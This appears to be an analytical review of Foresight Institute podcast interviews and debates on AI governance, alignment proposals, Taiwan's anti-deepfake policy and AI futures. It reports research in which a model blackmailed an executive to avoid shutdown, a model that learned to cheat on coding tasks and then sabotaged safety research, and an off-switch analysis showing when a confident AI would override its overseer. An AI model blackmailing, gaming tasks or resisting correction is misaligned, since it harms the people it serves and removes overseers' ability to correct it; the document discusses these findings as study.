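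The same history gives much less reason to think a ban would hold. Five countries besides the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have built nuclear weapons, and of these only South Africa later gave them up. The world has survived this, but if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, even one country building it would be disastrous.

Enforcement would also have to be harsher than under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jeff Rose, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Israel, India and Pakistan never signed the treaty and developed their weapons without anyone attacking them. Yudkowsky would have countries in their position bombed. Governments have bombed nuclear sites, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but such strikes have been rare and did not have to stop every programme in the world.

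AI is more similar to nuclear weapons when it comes to detection. Uranium enrichment needs specialised plants, and advanced AI needs chips that only a few factories can make. But the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, so inspectors would have to look for smaller data centres each year. Miller's objection therefore gives a stronger reason to doubt that a ban would last than to expect it to create a world ruler.

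### Duettmann on centralised and decentralised AI

Duettmann made the institute's case at greater length in her interview with Gus Docker, host of the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Her main worry about centralisation was that one set of values could become permanent. She argued that societies have improved because different groups tried different ways of living and learned from each other, and that nobody is likely to choose the right values for everyone on the first try.

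Docker pressed Duettmann on the risks of decentralisation. If anyone can download and modify a powerful model, many more people may be able to make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Duettmann accepted that the danger was real, and said that civilisation had "muddled through" so far and that nobody knew whether AI would favour attackers or defenders in the short run.

As remedies, she suggested that more people test systems for flaws, that developers build more specialised AI, and that engineers divide systems into parts with limited access, as in seL4. Docker asked whether that last idea was compatible with modern machine learning. Duettmann replied that she wasn't technical in the field and didn't know. This gap is important because a secure kernel can limit what an AI model has access to but can't make the model easier to verify.

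Docker then suggested a compromise in which companies and countries would develop AI in their own ways and an international body would control only the most extreme risks. Duettmann doubted that such a body would stay small. It would attract people who want power, give attackers a single target and gradually expand its role. Trying to create it could also be dangerous, because the more credible an American-led authority looked to China or Russia, the more reason they might have to strike before it was ready.

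Her alternative draws on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's idea of regulatory markets. Many parties would agree on which AI capabilities are too dangerous to develop, then use cryptography to check compliance without exposing company secrets. She cited ThinThread, a discontinued prototype at the US National Security Agency, as a precedent for this kind of selective access. It kept communications encrypted and revealed them to an analyst only when they set off specific tripwires.

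Docker asked how a developer could prove that it had no secret training run elsewhere. Duettmann agreed that this was an unsolved technical problem, but she thought even imperfect checks could build trust. Yudkowsky's treaty has the same problem, and he can't accept imperfect checks as easily. Otherwise, the two proposals are similar. A treaty that the United States, China and other powers enforced on one another would be the kind of agreement she described, with superintelligence on the list of things not to build.

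### Reactions to the debate

Few people seem to have written about the debate in any detail. One exchange took place on LessWrong under *When the AI Dam Breaks*, a September 2025 post arguing for giving AIs some legal rights and responsibilities so that they have a stake in the existing order. A commenter called Williawa replied with a story about a king with a trillion dollars in gold, three guards with batons and a billion very poor subjects. The subjects won't respect the king's property for long, and Williawa expected powerful AIs to treat human property the same way. Williawa also argued that AIs too weak to overturn the legal system would be controllable anyway, so the rights would add little.

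Williawa recommended the debate as a discussion of "similar dynamics" and called it "pretty interesting". The post's author liked Miller's "Madisonian" system, named after James Madison, who defended the separation of powers in the US Constitution. The author also hadn't previously come across the idea that AIs could coordinate by verifying each other's source code. Neither Williawa nor the author reported changing their mind. The author still thought a worldwide shutdown would never happen, because someone would always see an advantage in building more powerful AI, in secret if necessary.

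## The Existential Hope interviews and the course on AI futures

The Yudkowsky and Miller debate was unusual for the Foresight Institute because in most of its long recordings, Duettmann or Erkers talks to a single guest without an opponent. On the Existential Hope Podcast, the hosts ask guests what a positive future looks like to them and how their work contributes to it. They usually finish by asking for advice, often for young people who want to work on the same problem.

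Most of each interview on The Existential Hope Podcast is about the guest's work, and less of it is about what a good future could look like. Going by the chapter times on the podcast's page, the AI researcher Stuart Russell spent about five minutes of a 41-minute interview on a good AI future, and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis spent about one minute of a 43-minute interview on an ideal one.

The format gets experts to say what they are working towards, which rarely happens in a debate about extinction. But a guest who describes a good outcome doesn't have to say how likely it is or who would lose from it, and guests who appear separately don't have to reconcile their visions of the future. Gus Docker, who interviewed Duettmann on his own show, raised a different difficulty as a guest on this one. In Foresight Institute Radio's *Beyond Survival*, he compared the gap between today and the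 far future to the gap between the Stone Age and today. Someone in the Stone Age would probably have described a good future as one with more food.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has appeared on both the Existential Hope podcast and the much less friendly Doom Debates (2026). Doom Debates host Liron Shapira asked Tang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Tang answered "Not a Number", because nobody can see inside today's models well enough to estimate it, and stuck to a range of 0% to 100%. Yet Tang put the chance of a nuclear war that halves the world's population by 2100 at roughly 50%. Shapira was right to find this odd, because not knowing how a model works doesn't make one in a million as reasonable an estimate as one in two. The Existential Hope hosts asked Tang about past mistakes and the harm one person could do with AI, but spent more time on what has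 worked in Taiwan.

### How an AI could learn what people want

Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, thinks it is dangerous to give a fixed objective to a machine more capable than people. People are bad at stating objectives. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the AI scientist Dorsa Sadigh observed that anyone asked what they want from a self-driving car would answer "collision avoidance". A car with only that goal would stay parked. Russell would instead build machines whose only goal is to further human interests. They would start out unsure what those interests are and learn about them from what people do.

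Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose an AI assistant is considering selling a client's shares. It estimates a 60% chance that the sale would leave the client 10 units better off and a 40% chance that it would leave the client 10 units worse off. The client knows which is true and will switch the assistant off if the sale is a bad idea. The assistant has three options:

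- Sell at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Let the client decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Letting the client decide is best, so the assistant gains nothing by disabling the switch. This is a simple version of the off-switch game, a model that Russell and three colleagues published in 2016.

The result changes if the client makes mistakes. If the client chooses wrongly with probability q, letting the client decide is worth 6 − 10q, which is more than 2 only when q is below 0.4. More generally, if the assistant is confident to degree p that the sale is good, where p is at least one half, it accepts the switch only when

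q < 1 − p.

The client has to be less likely to be wrong than the assistant. An assistant that is 99% confident would override a client who is wrong 2% of the time.

The main objection to Russell's proposal is that its safety comes from the AI's uncertainty, which shrinks as the AI learns. Once an AI has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to let them overrule it. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Russell could reply that an AI that knew what people want wouldn't need an off switch. But an AI with a flawed model of human wishes could be just as confident, and people would need the switch then. It is also unclear how to apply the proposal to language models, which contain no explicit list of possible human goals to be unsure about.

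Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, wants to give AI better evidence of what people want. Developers currently train models partly on human ratings, such as which of two answers is better. Zander works on passive brain-computer interfaces, which use sensors outside the skull to detect mental states such as surprise, with no effort from the wearer. According to Foresight Institute's *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals*, he thinks these devices may be the most concrete path to solving AI alignment. Zander would use brain data to judge what a model does, whereas Markowitz's brain-tuning talk was about using it to improve a model's picture of the world.

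In an experiment that Zander and three colleagues published in 2016, volunteers watched a cursor jump around a grid. Software estimated from their brain signals whether they saw each jump as right or wrong, and made the right ones more likely. The cursor headed for the target even though the volunteers didn't know they were steering it.

A target on a grid is much simpler than a question about medicine or politics. A larger problem is that a quick reaction is not a considered judgement. People wince at good advice and enjoy flattery, so an AI that learned from their reactions could become very good at flattery. Zander warned that social networks could exploit unconscious reactions to manipulate people's political opinions, and he doubted that regulation alone would prevent it. The cursor experiment illustrates the risk, because the volunteers revealed preferences they had not chosen to express.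 Engineers can't easily remove this risk, because the signal that helps an AI serve someone also helps it exploit them. Zander co-founded a company in this field, so he has a commercial interest in the technology.

The two ideas might work better together. Russell's machine could treat a brain signal as weak evidence and give more weight to what the person says after thinking it over.

### Taiwan's deepfake advertisements

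Tang's interview contains the podcast's most impressive claim of practical success. In 2024, people in Taiwan often saw videos on Facebook or YouTube in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, appeared to give investment advice. Organised criminals had made the videos with AI, and Tang pointed out that the platforms earned money every time one appeared.

Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random people to ask what to do about deepfakes. According to The Existential Hope Podcast, 447 randomly selected citizens then "drafted Taiwan's deepfake legislation", and by 2025 deepfake ads had fallen by 94%.

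The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* confirms the 200,000 texts and the 447 participants, who met online in 44 groups on 23 March 2024. It also shows that 1,760 people, fewer than 1%, sent valid responses. The invitations were random, and the organisers matched participants to the population by age, sex and region, but the participants were still not typical, since about 88% had a college or graduate degree.

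The rest of the story is less accurate. The assembly's topic was how large platforms should use AI to improve the reliability of information, and scam advertising was only part of that. On Doom Debates, Tang credited the groups with the ideas of labelling ads as probable scams unless someone signs for them digitally and slowing connections to platforms that ignore the rules. The ministry's summary reports support for large fines and anonymous digital IDs, but lists neither of the ideas Tang mentioned. It also notes that the results correspond to an anti-fraud bill the cabinet had recently proposed. Tang's own account also makes clear that officials wrote the bill.

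Tang has also said that more than 85% of participants were happy with the final bundle of policies, but the ministry's figures of around 85% are for individual survey statements. After the discussion, 85.3% agreed that platforms should have primary responsibility for the reliability of information, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. Both can't have primary responsibility, so apparently many participants were willing to agree with almost anything that sounded reasonable.

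About 90% of participants already supported substantial fines for platforms before the discussion, and 85.5% did afterwards, so it did not win them over to regulation. Tang instead says that people polled alone want the government to stay away from censorship but find common ground in groups of ten. The discussion made participants more cautious. Support for forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms fell from 83% to 56%, which suggests that people had listened to the arguments against it.

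### What caused the fall in scam ads

Tang attributes the 94% figure to official sources. The closest published figures show a larger fall. The Taipei Times (2025) reported ministry data showing that fake celebrity ads fell from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 in June 2025, or by about 97%. DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* (2026), an analysis from a US defence research centre, reports that scam ads fell from 77,000 a week to below 900, or by about 99%. Both sets of figures include only the ads the ministry found, but a very large fall probably did happen.

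Tang's stronger claim on Doom Debates, that there are "no deepfake ads anymore", is wrong, since the ministry was still finding hundreds a week. In August 2025 it fined Meta, which owns Facebook, NT$2.5 million (about US$82,000) for failing to remove false ads in time. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Taipei's city government had notified the company of 1,763 infractions in under a month.

The anti-fraud law took effect on 31 July 2024 and put new duties on advertising platforms. Tang explained that anyone who tries to place a Facebook ad aimed at Taiwan now has to prove their identity, and that most scammers give up at that point. This is a plausible reason for much of the fall, but there are several others:

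- Google had restricted financial ads in Taiwan to licensed firms since 2022, as Liu (2024) reported.
- Police had a unit that sought the removal of about 50,000 scam ads in the second half of 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2024).
- The ministry opened a reporting mailbox for impersonated celebrities in late May 2024. By the end of August, some of the 44 who had joined were already seeing an improvement, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) announced.
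- The ministry itself credits AI scanning for the fall.
- Meta was also acting against scams elsewhere. Briefly's *Meta Touts Detection Efforts Ahead of Anti-Scam Summit* (2025) quotes the company as reporting that complaints about scam ads had fallen by more than 50% in 15 months.

Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026). KOCPC (2026), a Taiwanese technology site, puts the number for 2026 alone at over 3.1 million, or roughly 480,000 a month, up from about 350,000 a month before. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but identity checks don't seem to have solved the problem.

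The assembly probably explains very little of the fall. DKI APCSS credits the law, cooperation between agencies and companies, and automated detection, and never mentions the citizens. At most, the assembly helped the bill pass quickly, and the bill might well have passed quickly anyway because so many people were losing money. When Shapira asked whether the process had been overkill, Tang replied that the aim is to find ideas that sound obvious once people hear them. That is a fair defence of the assembly as a way to show legislators that the public agrees, but it isn't evidence that the assembly reduced fraud.

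The institute released the interview as part of its AI Pathways series, which is about the choices people can still make over how AI is built. It also used that name for two scenarios set in 2035. In one, society limits AI to controllable tools. The other follows d/acc, a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, to develop defensive and decentralising technologies faster than dangerous ones.

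Identity checks are a good example of the defensive half of d/acc, because they work even when nobody can tell a fake video from a real one. Taiwan's digital identity wallet is also decentralised, and lets people prove that they are over 18 without revealing their exact age. But Facebook checks its advertisers because a government can fine it, so the podcast's best example of d/acc relied on a central authority, although Duettmann distrusts such authorities.

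### Narrow AI, paid data and gradual disempowerment

The podcast's guests disagree a good deal about how much AI to build. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks nobody will be able to control a superintelligence and wants developers to stick to narrow AI, which does one kind of task. The Foresight Institute describes him as hopeful about what narrow AI could do in areas from politics to health. The obvious model is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins but can't do anything else, which makes it hard to see how it could seize power.

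Yampolskiy's proposal would cost companies more now than when he made it. The same general-purpose model can now prove theorems, write software and answer letters, so a company that builds only narrow systems gives up a lot of money. Narrow AI is probably safer, but someone would have to make developers limit themselves to it.

In his interview on The Existential Hope Podcast, Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft Research, described AI as a collaboration among the people whose data it learned from, not as an alien mind. He thinks these people should therefore be paid, and that new kinds of creative work could grow up around contributing to AI. He prefers this to a universal basic income, which he considers unstable.

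Trask's plan to pay data owners for each prediction is similar, and under both plans the average payment would be small. If AI companies with $100 billion in annual revenue gave a tenth of it to a billion contributors, the average would be $10 a year. Lanier could answer that people who contribute something new and useful would get much more. Some people could then make a decent living from the payments, but they would be a poor replacement for a basic income that everyone receives.

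In October 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, discussed a problem that he and five co-authors call gradual disempowerment. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies need people as staff and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

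If Duvenaud is right, Lanier's contributors would lose their bargaining power as soon as AI could improve without them. Miller's multipolar future would be at risk too, because competition drives the process. A country that kept people in jobs that AI did better would fall behind one that didn't. The best reply is that people still have votes and property, and could use them to secure a share of what AI produces. This seems possible, but they would have to do it before they became economically unnecessary, and most governments have barely started.

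### Whether AI learned to be a villain from fiction

Diamandis founded the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs competitions with large prizes. He recently launched a $3.5 million contest for optimistic science fiction, partly to provide better training data. He argues that almost every story about AI is dystopian and that AI models have learned how to behave from these stories. His main example is blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude.

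The blackmail took place in a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers let AI models manage the email of an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and models from other companies often did the same.

The set-up resembles a thriller, and the models may have picked up the behaviour from fiction, but one result suggests that Claude was not simply playing a part in a story. When the researchers asked Claude to consider first whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If it had been playing a part, the opposite would have been more likely.

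Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the general idea much more directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained language models from scratch, varying how much of the training text described AI behaving badly or well. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

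So Diamandis is right that what people write about AI can influence how it behaves, but Hollywood is only one source, and safety researchers' warnings may also contribute. Bad behavior can have other causes too. In another 2025 study, Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research, though nobody had trained it to do that.

The competition is unlikely to make much difference to AI models. A handful of films would be a tiny part of the training data, and developers can generate millions of pages about well-behaved AI themselves, as Tice and colleagues did. Optimistic films may do more for the people who watch them.

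### The worldbuilding course

In 2025 the institute and the Future of Life Institute released a free online course on AI futures. It teaches worldbuilding, in which students describe a possible future society in detail and then ask how the world could get there. The institute had used the method before, and an older podcast episode features the winner of a worldbuilding contest, whose entry was called "Cities of Orare". In Foresight Institute Radio's *On How Speculative Worlds Can Help Us Demand A Better Future*, the historian and novelist Ada Palmer discussed how fiction and history can help people rethink what is possible.

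Worldbuilding forces people to be specific. A student who has to describe an ordinary day in 2045 must decide who owns the robots, a question that the goal of AI "benefiting everyone" leaves open. But details make a story more convincing while making it less likely. If a future depends on ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it has about an 11% chance of coming true.

Several of the course's guest lectures became podcast episodes. The speakers included Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, and Glen Weyl, an economist who wrote the book *Plurality* with Tang. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, distinguished between tool AI, which helps people do things, and replacement AI, which does things in their place.

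Aguirre set out the reasoning in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, which considers three properties of AI systems: intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold is highly intelligent at one task, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A system strong in all three can take a person's place, and Aguirre wants governments to prevent developers from building such systems, partly by limiting computing power.

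Aguirre's position is more flexible than Yampolskiy's, because it allows a tool to be general as long as a person stays in charge. It is also harder to enforce, because the same model can suggest a line of code to a programmer or write a whole program unsupervised. By late 2026, companies were selling agents that often complete a day's worth of skilled software work, so existing products can now be used on either side of Aguirre's line.

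Many of these guests make the same case to much larger audiences. Russell explained his proposal on Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* years before he appeared on the Existential Hope Podcast. In December 2025 he spoke for two hours on The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, whose full title includes a warning that 2030 might be "the point of no return". The Foresight Institute called its episode "The safest AI might be one that doesn't know what we want". A listener who now agrees with Russell could easily have heard both and might not remember which one was persuasive.
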